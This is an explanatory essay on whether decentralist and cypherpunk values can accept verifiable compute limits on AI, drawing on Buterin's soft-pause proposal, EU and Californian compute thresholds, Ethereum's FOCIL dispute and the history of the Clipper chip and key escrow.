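# Whether Decentralist Values Can Accept Verifiable Limits on Dangerous AI Development

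## The dispute and the terms it uses

A limit on AI development is a rule that forbids some kinds of work on artificial intelligence, most often training models above a certain size. Such limits became a public question in March 2023. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* recounts that more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked all laboratories that month to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The idea divides decentralists, who want power over technology spread among many parties, with no single point of control. They worry about what a few firms or governments could do with very capable AI, but also about what somebody could do with the power to switch AI off.

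The dispute is clearest around Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator. Vitalik Buterin, one of its founders, wrote in *d/acc* (2025) that if he became convinced that legal liability was too weak a remedy for AI risk, he would want a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run AI models. Engineers would build the means in advance and leave it idle until an emergency. This arrangement is known as a standby pause, though Buterin calls it a soft pause. He preferred it to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a halt to the building of large data centres, as Basu (2026) reported in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI*. By November 2026 he had also become more favourable to slower building.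 According to Frances (2026), in *Crypto Bubble Check*, he argued that better algorithms will let today's data centres do in four years what bigger ones could do in two, so the delay is short, and the world can use the time to strengthen its defences against cyberattacks and biological risks.

His opponents see a switch of this kind as a tyrant's tool. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, which comes from outside crypto, contains the bluntest statement of this view. According to the essay, the global governance needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of "permanent global tyranny" by an unacceptable amount. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the company Extropic and posts as Beff Jezos, made a similar charge on the podcast Manifold, saying that "doomers" want to kill variance so that they can have more control. Hardliners reject every enforceable limit on AI development,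 however it is designed, because they expect capture, meaning that whoever enforces the limit will use it to benefit a firm, a state or a faction. Other critics doubt that the plan could work. One user told Buterin that a cut of 90 to 99 per cent was naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that the task was daunting but that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult.

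In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at 8 or 9 per cent. He also warned that giving one organisation all the power would create a Big Brother "from which there is no escape". The two sides largely agree that a central authority is dangerous, but they disagree about whether anyone can build a limit on AI development that works without one.

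### What decentralists value

The tradition goes back to the cypherpunks, programmers who gathered on a mailing list in 1992 and, according to Hack Curio's *Cypherpunks Write Code*, preached privacy and anonymity through cryptography. Their best-known text, Hughes's *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto* (March 1993), distinguishes privacy from secrecy and defines privacy as "the power to selectively reveal oneself to the world". This definition allows disclosure if the person chooses what to disclose, so a developer who proves one fact about a training run and keeps the rest private stays within it. Hughes also relied on dispersal for protection, arguing that nobody can shut down a system that is dispersed widely enough.

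Ethereum inherited both ideas. In March 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of Ethereum's development, published a mandate, which its *The Promise of Ethereum* (2026) introduced as part constitution and part manifesto. The mandate's first principle is that "a user has the final say over their identities, assets, actions ...". Four properties follow, which the foundation treats as indivisible: censorship resistance (nobody can block a user's valid transaction), open-source code, privacy and security. The mandate also contains a walkaway test, under which Ethereum must be able to carry on if the foundation disappears. The Defiant's *Is the EF Mandate What Ethereum Needs?* describes a split in the community between cypherpunks and pragmatists who want more attention to practical concerns.

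Decentralists also value the right to leave. Users who dislike a change to an open-source blockchain can copy the code and continue under the old rules, and Buterin has called Ethereum an escape hatch that keeps any one person, organisation or ideology from total victory in cyberspace. Blockchain Commons, a group that works on digital identity, quotes that remark with approval but objects to his listing Starlink among the technologies that protect people from outside pressure. The group answered that one corporation owns Starlink, so the protection lasts only for as long as the owner chooses to provide it. The argument is typical of decentralists, who consider what the next owner could do, however well the present one behaves.

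Some entrepreneurs have carried the same values into AI. Axios' *Decentralizers look to break giants' hold over AI* reported that start-ups in 2024 were pooling chips and data through blockchains, and that one founder described decentralized AI as a new form of censorship resistance. The Advocates' *Can a Privacy-Based Ecosystem Unlock the Self-Governed Mind* presents Erik Voorhees, a Bitcoin entrepreneur who now runs Venice AI, as moving from separating money and state to separating mind and state.

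A worldwide limit on AI is hard to reconcile with almost every item on this list. Someone must be able to stop a computation, and the limit works only if large developers cannot leave. Privacy is the exception, because cryptography may allow checks that expose very little information.

### d/acc and e/acc

Buterin set out his programme, d/acc, in an essay of late 2023. The "d" stands for defence, decentralization, democracy and differential. The programme would speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as vaccines, air filtering and secure software, and would favour those that spread power. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, quotes the complaint behind it, that too many plans to save the world involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best. In this account, defence and decentralization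 support each other. When attack is easy, people either live with constant danger or accept a protector who then stays in power permanently. Small, free communities can look after themselves where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the view that nobody should slow technological progress, including AI. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, a podcast debate between Buterin and Verdon, contrasts pushing forward as quickly as possible with accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Verdon's case is also partly about power. According to MEXC, he holds that broad, competitive progress spreads power faster than regulation can concentrate it. On Manifold, he added an argument from computer science that a market lets many people search for ideas at once, while a regime that suppresses variety stops exploring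 and only exploits what it already has.

The dispute depends largely on how AI capability grows. If one laboratory is a year behind another and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable, and competition keeps the two close. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he worries about growth that itself speeds up. If capability doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and grows eightfold in the third, the same one-year lead makes the leader twice, then four times, then eight times as capable. A single sudden breakthrough would be worse still, because whoever made it could find the next ones before anybody else. Verdon's trust in competition looks reasonable if the growth rate stays constant, but if it accelerates, open competition can itself end in the monopoly that both men oppose.

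Buterin opposes a general slowdown in technology. He thinks delay is very harmful, and he expects a general slowdown to be unstable because anyone who cheated would get ahead. He therefore proposes only a short pause, to be used in an emergency.

### Why limits aim at compute

Training a model takes data, algorithms and chips. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, and a copy leaves little trace. Chips are physical objects, a large training run needs thousands of them in one or a few places, and the buildings that hold them use a great deal of electricity. According to Nautilus, researchers who want a pause look to hardware because training requires large-scale infrastructure and because several firms hold near-monopolies in the chip supply chain. The second reason ought to make a decentralist uneasy, because a near-monopoly is a chokepoint, a place where one party can stop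 everybody else. Chokepoints make a chip rule practical, but they also make it dangerous if the wrong people control them.

Engineers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. A standard estimate needs just two numbers:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments of the training text. The six comes from the work per parameter per token. Running a token through the model costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about four more. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

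C = 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100, would need about 475 years to perform 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Ten thousand of them would need about 17 days. Doing this much computation in a practical amount of time therefore takes a large number of chips, which a verifier can look for.

The estimate is rough. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should count only the active ones. The formula also leaves out inference (running the finished model) and later stages of training. Buterin has warned against rules that fit the conditions of one moment too closely. His examples are DeepSeek's V3 model, which reportedly cost only $6 million to train, and the shift of spending from training to inference.

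Ordinary computer owners have a different worry, which is that chips would control what they can do on their own machines. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who runs old server hardware at home dreaded such chips. Buterin's plan covers only industrial hardware, partly because of this worry.

### Setting, verifying and enforcing a limit

Setting, verifying and enforcing a limit are separate acts that people often conflate. Setting a limit means choosing the line, for instance that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Verifying it means finding out whether developers stay below the line. Enforcing it means stopping or punishing those who do not. The last two are easily confused, as in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate. Its participants imagined a ban on models with more training compute than GPT-4, which states would "enforce" at home by monitoring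 high-performance chips and abroad by banning chip exports. The export ban is enforcement, but monitoring alone is verification, since it only lets a government find out who has broken the rule.

The distinction between verification and enforcement matters because decentralists can accept one and object to the other. A developer can prove compliance to the public without giving anyone the power to shut anything down. But verification without enforcement may achieve little. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that a company which holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, and that in 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. With a verifiable limit, outsiders can check a developer's compliance without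 taking its word for it, so each company could at least see whether the others were complying. It is less clear whether this would be enough to keep them complying.

### Four cryptographic tools

A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep a file private now and prove later that it has not been changed. The developer combines the file, such as the log of a training run, with some random data, computes a short fingerprint of the result and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the fingerprint, and the developer cannot later swap in a different file that matches it. If a dispute arises, the developer reveals the file and the random data, and anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the published one.

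A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, identical except in colour, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and she would get through twenty rounds about once in a million attempts. Ben is eventually convinced that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. A developer could in principle use a committed training log in the same way, proving that the run stayed under the limit while keeping the model and the data private. The proof would not cover runs that nobody recorded.

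Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about what it is or what it is running. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip, the chip signs with it, and outsiders check the signature against a public key. They have to trust the manufacturer and that nobody has extracted the secret key. Blockchain Commons already complains that many digital wallets depend on attestation systems run by Apple and Google.

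A multi-party signature takes effect only when enough keyholders sign, as with a joint bank account that requires both partners' signatures on a cheque. When there are three keyholders and all must sign, any one of them can veto the decision, which no single holder can do if two signatures are enough. Buterin's pause would require all three signatures.

### Four questions for every scheme

A limit on dangerous AI development requires someone with the power to refuse a training run. A decentralist will want to know how many parties share that power, whether they are really rivals, and who can refuse them when they try to widen the limit.

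Buterin expects any government that passes an AI safety rule to exempt its own military by default, along with the companies that work closely with it. Exemptions can also divide the public into classes. He regards limits on what a model may do as much less harmful than limits on who may use it. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he fears a society in which people's credentials and nationality determine the quality of the model they get.

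A verifier might learn only a yes or no, or it might learn the location of every chip, the developer's code and data, and even the customers' conversations. A later, less friendly verifier can use whatever an earlier one collected, so making the verifier unable to see information protects it better than a promise not to look.

The scheme may fail by missing a dangerous run, or by stopping harmless work because a key is lost or one signatory refuses to sign. It may also keep working perfectly after someone has captured it. Guarding against one failure can make another worse. A switch that defaults to off, for example, is safer against a runaway AI but more useful for blackmail. Some schemes will also become less effective as computers improve. Buterin expects that in about five years a laptop will be able to do what takes a supercomputer today, and he considers his own pause a stopgap.

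## Credible neutrality as a test of compute limits in law

Decentralists had a test for whether a rule deserves trust before they began to argue about limits on AI. Buterin (2020) set it out in *Credible Neutrality as a Guiding Principle*, an essay about blockchains, markets and social media. The test applies to mechanisms, which he defines as algorithms plus incentives. A mechanism turns what many people do or want into a decision, as an auction turns bids into a buyer and a price. It is credibly neutral if anyone can easily see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against particular people. Paying 2 ETH, Ethereum's currency, to whoever mines a block passes the test, but paying 1,000 coins to Bob because he has written a lot of code fails it, however good the code is. Similarly, a government policy of granting a 20-year patent for any invention passes, while appointing a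 committee to distribute $1 billion among cancer researchers does not.

For neutrality to be credible, participants must see that the rule is fair and that everyone else sees this too. Otherwise, they will expect the others to abandon it. This would matter greatly for an AI limit shared by rival states, because a government that thinks its rival regards the limit as rigged will expect cheating and prepare to cheat too.

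The essay gives four principles for building such a mechanism. Its designers should not write specific people or outcomes into it, so that the result depends on what participants do. Its rules should be public, and outsiders should be able to check that the operators follow them, although the inputs can stay private. The mechanism should be simple, because someone who can adjust fifty interacting parameters can probably find a setting that favours a friend, which is much harder with one or two. Its designers should also rarely change it, because they can't know who will benefit from a rule in ten years, but each revision lets them use new information about who would benefit.

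Buterin then warns against "neutrality maximalism", the view that people should not do something unless they can do it neutrally. For example, blockchains pay miners by a neutral formula but have no equally neutral way to pay developers, so developers often get only thanks and the code is worse for it. He adds that a mechanism must also solve the problem it is for, and that a neutral one can still be terrible, as critics say of patents. Where no neutral mechanism exists yet, he would temporarily accept an imperfect one with a time limit or an easy exit in case it goes wrong. Hardliners on AI come close to neutrality maximalism, but they also predict that somebody will capture the limit, which the essay does not refute.

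### Sanctioned transactions on Ethereum

Ethereum's developers have fought over what neutrality requires in practice. In August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, blacklisted Tornado Cash, a service that hides the path of payments. Ethereum's validators lock up a deposit and vote on which blocks of transactions the network accepts. Ameen Soleimani, founder of the privacy project Privacy Pools, says that some 90 per cent of them declined to include transactions connected with Tornado Cash after the blacklisting, according to DL News' *Ethereum devs lock-in controversial censorship resistance proposal for coming Hegota upgrade* (2026). The payments still went through, because one willing validator was enough, but they took about ten times as long, an average of two minutes at twelve seconds a block.

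Many developers want a stronger guarantee, partly because a few specialised firms, called builders, now assemble most blocks. *EIP-7805* (Thiery, D'Amato and colleagues, 2024) proposed Fork-Choice Enforced Inclusion Lists, or FOCIL. For each block, the software selects a committee of 16 validators, and each member publishes a short list of transactions waiting in the public queue. The builder of the next block must include the listed transactions unless the block is full or a transaction is no longer valid, and the other validators vote only for a block that follows this rule. DL News therefore overstates the rule in saying that it forces in every transaction.

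One honest committee member is enough to get a transaction listed. If 90 per cent of validators refused to list a transaction, the chance that all 16 members refused would be 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 per cent. The transaction would therefore have about an 81 per cent chance of being listed at the first attempt, if the willing members had room for it. Without FOCIL, its chance of reaching a willing validator would be 10 per cent.

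Soleimani objected that this puts American validators at legal risk. At present they can leave out sanctioned transactions and keep validating, but under FOCIL they would have to help process those transactions or stop taking part. Cryptonews' *Vitalik Buterin uses FOCIL framework to reaffirm Ethereum’s impartiality* (2025) reported that he warned of prison sentences of up to 20 years. Buterin replied that the network's neutrality, which he called its "dumb pipe" property, needs several lines of defence, including one that should hold even if two builders produce 99 per cent of blocks.

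*FOCIL on Ethereum and legally credible neutrality*, by goodcrypto, reaches the opposite legal conclusion from Soleimani's. Its premise is that the law holds people responsible for what they control. Validators therefore have a better claim to be neutral infrastructure if refusing a payment would break the network's rules than if they were free to refuse it. The argument is weakest for committee members, who choose what to list and can be identified from their lists. Anonymous lists would make a violation harder to prove, but goodcrypto concedes that they would not make it legal.

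The immediate danger has receded, though a future government could still blacklist another service. The Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry group, argued that the sanctions guidance never required validators to screen transactions. In November 2024 an appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable code was not property the government could block, and OFAC lifted the sanctions in March 2025, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

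FOCIL may also achieve less than its supporters hope. Two researchers at Flashbots, a company that works on block building, argued that it would not help 99 per cent of the transactions that builders are known to exclude today. Builders avoid some of these because they are slow to handle, and many sensitive transactions never enter the public queue. The developers went ahead anyway, and *Ethereum aims for quantum-safe L1 by 2029 as Hegotá upgrade takes form* (The Block, September 2026) reported that the Ethereum Foundation had rated FOCIL "must-ship" for the network's Hegotá upgrade.

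In this dispute, many decentralists preferred an enforced rule to individual discretion because they thought the rule was neutral, so they evidently don't object to all enforcement. But a hardliner could accept FOCIL and still reject a compute limit. FOCIL requires validators to include transactions, whereas a compute limit stops developers from using more than a set amount of compute. A validator who dislikes FOCIL can also leave the network, but a developer could not move out of reach of a worldwide limit.

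### The four rules applied to real thresholds

The main compute thresholds now in law trigger duties and do not cap the size of a training run. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the EU AI Act's text as of 27 July 2026, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with these capabilities is classed as having systemic risk. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) points out that the provider of such a model must monitor it after release and report serious incidents, while providers of models without systemic risk have no comparable duties.

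California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two figures, and Illinois also has a revenue test. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which the company reported training with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European compute threshold but below the Californian one.

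All of these numbers formally satisfy the rule against naming people. Anyone who trains a large enough model is covered. The revenue test is weaker because legislators who choose $500 million can look up which AI companies earn that much. In the EU, the Commission can also designate an individual model that it judges equivalent in capability or impact, which is closer to the cancer committee than to the patent. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, the kind of exemption Buterin expects from governments.

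US export controls on AI chips openly break this rule. They combine a performance threshold, which treats all chips alike, with a list of destinations, so a fast chip needs a licence to go to China but not to the Netherlands. Laws to track exported chips would build the same distinction into the hardware. The controls may be good policy, but they are meant to favour one group of countries over another. A Chinese official has no reason to see them as neutral, so they are a poor model for a limit that China would have to accept.

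Every threshold does worse on open and checkable execution. The laws are public, but the FLOP count comes from the developer. An outsider can estimate it from the numbers of parameters and training tokens, but many leading developers publish neither. Revenue is easier to check, at least for a listed company with audited accounts. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple and that outsiders can verify.

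A limit set as a single number is about as simple as a rule can be, although people can still argue about what it includes, such as compute spent on generating artificial training text. But compute is only a proxy for danger. The European Commission (2025) published research reports on other criteria, including a model's capabilities, behaviour and reach. These could describe the risk better, but they would also give the regulator more parameters to adjust, and so more room to favour someone without saying so.

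The EU does very well on the last rule, that a mechanism should seldom change. Its compute threshold still reflects the technology of 2023, which is also the main complaint against it.

### Fixed numbers and updated ones

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, shows how quickly a numerical threshold can become outdated. The bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety measures from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune. Buterin disagreed with critics who called it a threat to open source, since even Llama 3 was probably below the threshold. He criticized the bill instead as "overfitted to the present-day situation" because it relied on training cost.

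A compute threshold only partly escapes this criticism. DeepSeek's V3 model, Buterin's example of cheap training, has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This amount of compute is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one, yet the model was among the best in the world when DeepSeek released it.

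A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold unless it is lowered. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more developers cross it with models that are no longer remarkable, which is a reason to raise it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, in the light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", to reflect the state of the art. It does not specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. That depends on whether the law is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger or only the few most advanced ones.

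Whoever decides whether to update the threshold will attract lobbying. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also favoured a revision and a way for providers to rebut the presumption. An update can therefore be technically sound and still be a favour to particular companies, and outsiders will struggle to tell which motive prevailed.

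The Commission has so far avoided the charge of favouritism by leaving the threshold unchanged. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The July text still sets it at 10²⁵. The Act also provides for a panel of independent experts, but the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* does not list the threshold among the topics the panel discussed in November 2026.

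One remedy would be to write the updates into the law in advance. A legislature that wanted to keep covering the same level of capability could use this formula:

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/h)

T₀ is the starting threshold, t is the time since the law took effect, and h is the time it takes for the compute needed for a given capability to halve. Suppose the law starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and h is one year. The threshold would fall without any official having to make a decision, dropping below the compute used in a training run the size of DeepSeek's V3 after about 19 months and reaching 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years.

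The formula does well on Buterin's rules. It has two parameters, anyone can calculate next year's threshold, and lobbyists get one chance to influence it, when they can't be sure which companies will later be near the line. But the threshold depends heavily on h. With a halving time of eight months, it would be 4.4 × 10²³ after three years, about a third of the figure above. If progress then sped up or slowed down, the legislature would have to keep a wrong threshold or reopen the formula to lobbying. SB 1047 itself would have automatically raised its dollar amounts with consumer prices, moving the line up while the cost of a given capability was falling.

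A falling threshold has another drawback for decentralists. With a one-year halving time, it would reach about 10²² FLOP after ten years, which a single H100 can perform in roughly nine months, so a law written for giant laboratories would then cover hobbyists. The legislature could instead set the threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest training run any developer has declared, so that it rose with the industry. But the threshold would then no longer track danger, and the leading developer could keep smaller rivals under regulation by declaring less compute than it had used.

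The fail-safe in Buterin's 2020 essay suits this problem better than a perfect formula would. The threshold could follow a published schedule for a few years and then lapse unless the legislature renewed it. The drawback is that companies that dislike the rule would only need to block its renewal. For a decentralist, that is probably a better risk than a permanent rule, because a captured rule would need new votes to survive. However, no schedule can help if developers get dangerous capabilities mainly from inference, because a training-compute threshold doesn't count the compute used for inference.

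### Unequal effects of an equal rule

A threshold can be worded neutrally and still help some people more than others. Companies just below the European threshold avoid duties that their larger competitors bear, so governments with local firms near it care where it is set. Companies far above it may also benefit, since they can afford lawyers and safety staff more easily than a newcomer can. Similarly, Ethereum's FOCIL applies to all validators, but those in the United States bear more of the legal risk.

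Buterin anticipated this objection in 2020 and conceded most of it. He wrote that neutrality is "never total" and that even a flat reward for mining favours people with cheap electricity and good access to hardware. But he argued that some mechanisms are much more neutral than others. A numerical compute limit that applies to any developer leaves less room for favouritism than an official who approves training runs one by one. If all unequal effects counted against a rule, property rights and patents would fail the test too.

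This reply works well for thresholds that trigger reporting duties, because a company that crosses one can still compete. It is much weaker for a cap, which some pause advocates want. If governments banned all training above 10²⁶ FLOP, companies that had already trained models above that limit could keep selling them, and no other company could catch up by doing the same. A cap that also restricted the use of those models would be more neutral, because the leaders would lose their advantage too. But it would give the companies best able to resist the cap a strong reason to do so.

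## The Clipper chip and the fight over key escrow

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a court order decrypt them. It relied on key escrow, in which third parties hold copies of decryption keys for the authorities to use. Opponents of chip-based limits on AI still cite this attempt to build a control into hardware.

The plan began as a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992, which fitted between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES, the standard American cipher of the time. Matt Blaze, then a new researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to escape wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, hurriedly drew up an alternative. AT&T agreed to use it after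 the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices.

Officials could also put pressure on firms through export controls. Americans could legally encrypt whatever they liked, but exporters of encryption needed the kind of licence that arms dealers need. According to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, firms that did not want to make two versions of a product often sold only the weaker, exportable one. Clipper offered them strong encryption that they could hope to export.

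The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, presented the scheme as voluntary. When asked whether the administration would restrict stronger products if the scheme failed, officials deferred the question to a later review. The New York Times (1994) reported that industry executives saw a government standard as a first step towards prescribing the technology for everyone. Their view was better founded than they could have known, because the FBI had argued in a classified 1992 report for prohibiting any cryptography that police could not decrypt in real time.

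### How the escrow worked

Each chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Mykotronx, the company that programmed the chips, gave every one a serial number and its own secret key, called the unit key. Two government agencies would each hold a share of the unit key, U:

U = A ⊕ B

The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If A is 0110 and B is 1101, then U is 1011. The real keys had 80 bits. An agency that holds only A learns nothing about U, because for every possible U there is some B that would produce it.

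For each call, the two devices agreed on a new encryption key, called the session key. Each chip also sent a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, and the receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had received one that looked valid. The 128-bit LEAF contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit session key encrypted with the unit key, and a 16-bit checksum for testing whether the data was intact. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all the devices shared.

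Agents with a wiretap order would record the call and its LEAF, then decrypt the LEAF with the family key to read the chip's serial number. They would show their authorisation to both escrow agencies, which would each hand over a share of that chip's unit key. The agents could combine the shares to recover the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the conversation.

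Only part of the protection was mathematical. Neither agency could recover a key without the other, but nothing in the chip checked for a court order, and a unit key could open every call the chip had encrypted, including calls the order did not cover. People had to trust the agencies' procedures to require an order and to keep decryption within its limits.

They also had to trust that the agencies would resist pressure. The White House had promised to give the shares to "two independent entities". In February 1994 the administration chose the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury, both of which answer to the president. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote the free encryption program PGP, told the Senate in 1996 that bad people sometimes win elections. He warned that if the wrong technical infrastructure were in place, a government led by such people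 could watch every move its opponents made and might be the last one Americans elected.

### Blaze's discovery

The NSA gave Blaze a card called Tessera, which brought the same kind of escrow to computers, and agreed to let him publish his results. He used it to study how the chips forced users to send the LEAF. In his 1994 paper, "Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard", he reported that they did this badly. A receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the police could use the LEAF. It relied on the checksum, which was too short to seriously hinder forgery. A user could therefore keep the strong encryption and defeat the escrow.

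The discovery made the front page of The New York Times. Blaze told the newspaper that the flaw would not let a third party break into a coded conversation, so it harmed the police rather than callers. Some later accounts wrongly say the opposite. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, for example, describes a design flaw that "allowed unauthorized access" through the back door.

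NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while letting police benefit from lawful wiretaps. That was a fair answer for suspects who took no precautions, but the White House had justified the chip by pointing to terrorists and drug dealers, who had the most reason to take precautions. Such criminals could also have bought a different product, since the scheme was voluntary.

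The government had offered to let outside experts examine Skipjack and publish their findings. Their review would not have exposed the flaw, because the cipher was sound and the flaw was in the escrow protocol around it. Blaze found it because the NSA let him experiment with a working device.

### Opposition and sales

A *Time*/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans in early 1994 found that two-thirds thought the privacy of phone calls more important than preserving police wiretaps. After interviewers told them about Clipper, 80 per cent opposed it. McCandlish (1994) sent these figures to the cypherpunks' mailing list in *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper (...when informed)*. Campaigners also delivered a petition with more than 47,000 signatures to the White House. Their press release, *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*, gave the 80 per cent figure without mentioning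 that interviewers had first explained the chip, which made an informed reaction look like settled public opinion. When the government asked for comments on the proposed standard, it received about 300 letters against and two in favour, but adopted the standard anyway.

The government turned out to be the only major customer for the AT&T devices. Officials planned to buy 9,000 of them for about $9 million, and The White House (1993) told the Attorney General to pay with money from forfeited assets. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's caption to a photograph of the device, most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. No company besides AT&T ever made a full product with the chip. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* gives the initial price of a programmed chip as $26, while encryption software cost almost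 nothing to copy.

EFF, a digital rights group, considers the Clipper proposal dead by 1996, but the administration kept pursuing key escrow. In July 1996 it proposed that "trusted private sector parties" should hold the keys instead of federal agencies. It now called the idea key recovery and presented it partly as a service to customers who lost their own keys. In October Vice President Al Gore offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys, up from 40 bits, if they committed to building key recovery into future products. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. The export licences lasted only six months, and a company could lose its licence if it made no progress on key recovery.

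Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to develop key recovery, and its membership grew to more than fifty. Abroad, France supported the American plan in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it on civil liberties grounds. The OECD declined to endorse key escrow in May 1997, the European Commission rejected it in October, and the policy ended around then.

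Cypherpunks can claim some of the credit for defeating key escrow, but Jarvis and Martin give most of it to industry. They interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, and most thought the decisive argument was that foreigners would not buy products the US government could open. A 1993 industry survey had already counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. None of the interviewees thought Blaze's discovery had decided the matter, and the policy lasted three years after it. The interviews are thin evidence, because they record eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier. One interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, credited court rulings and public anger about privacy. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer from 1992 to 1994, thought privacy groups could not have won without Silicon Valley. He also doubted that foreign customers were a fatal problem,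 because each country could have held the keys for devices sold there.

In January 2000 officials replaced the export rules that had given the government its leverage. The new rules let ordinary commercial products use strong encryption without a special licence. Industry regarded the change as a victory, according to *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000).

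### The argument over exceptional access

Exceptional access means any arrangement that lets the authorities read encrypted data without the user's help. The best-known case against it is *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997). The eleven specialists who wrote it, including Blaze, examined the risks and costs of providing such access and set aside whether police ought to have it.

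Their central objection is that escrow creates a second way to get at the message. An attacker who would otherwise have to get the key from one of the people talking can instead bribe an official or break into the database that holds everyone's keys. The database becomes a more valuable target as it grows, and the people who run it must answer requests from many police forces quickly without being fooled by a forged one.

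Escrow also conflicts with forward secrecy, which means destroying session keys after use so that someone who later steals a device cannot read earlier messages. An escrow system must keep those messages recoverable, so a thief who obtained the escrowed keys could decrypt years of recorded traffic. The specialists concluded that a secure system on the scale governments wanted would be enormously complex and far beyond the field's competence at the time.

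Many of the same people returned to the subject when police renewed their demands. *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, argued that exceptional access would do even more damage than in the 1990s because so much more of life had moved online. It also warned that messaging companies have users in many countries, so if one government can demand access, others will demand it too, including some that would use it against dissidents. It urged legislators to reject any return to the policy of the 1990s unless supporters produced a concrete technical proposal and answered detailed questions about it.

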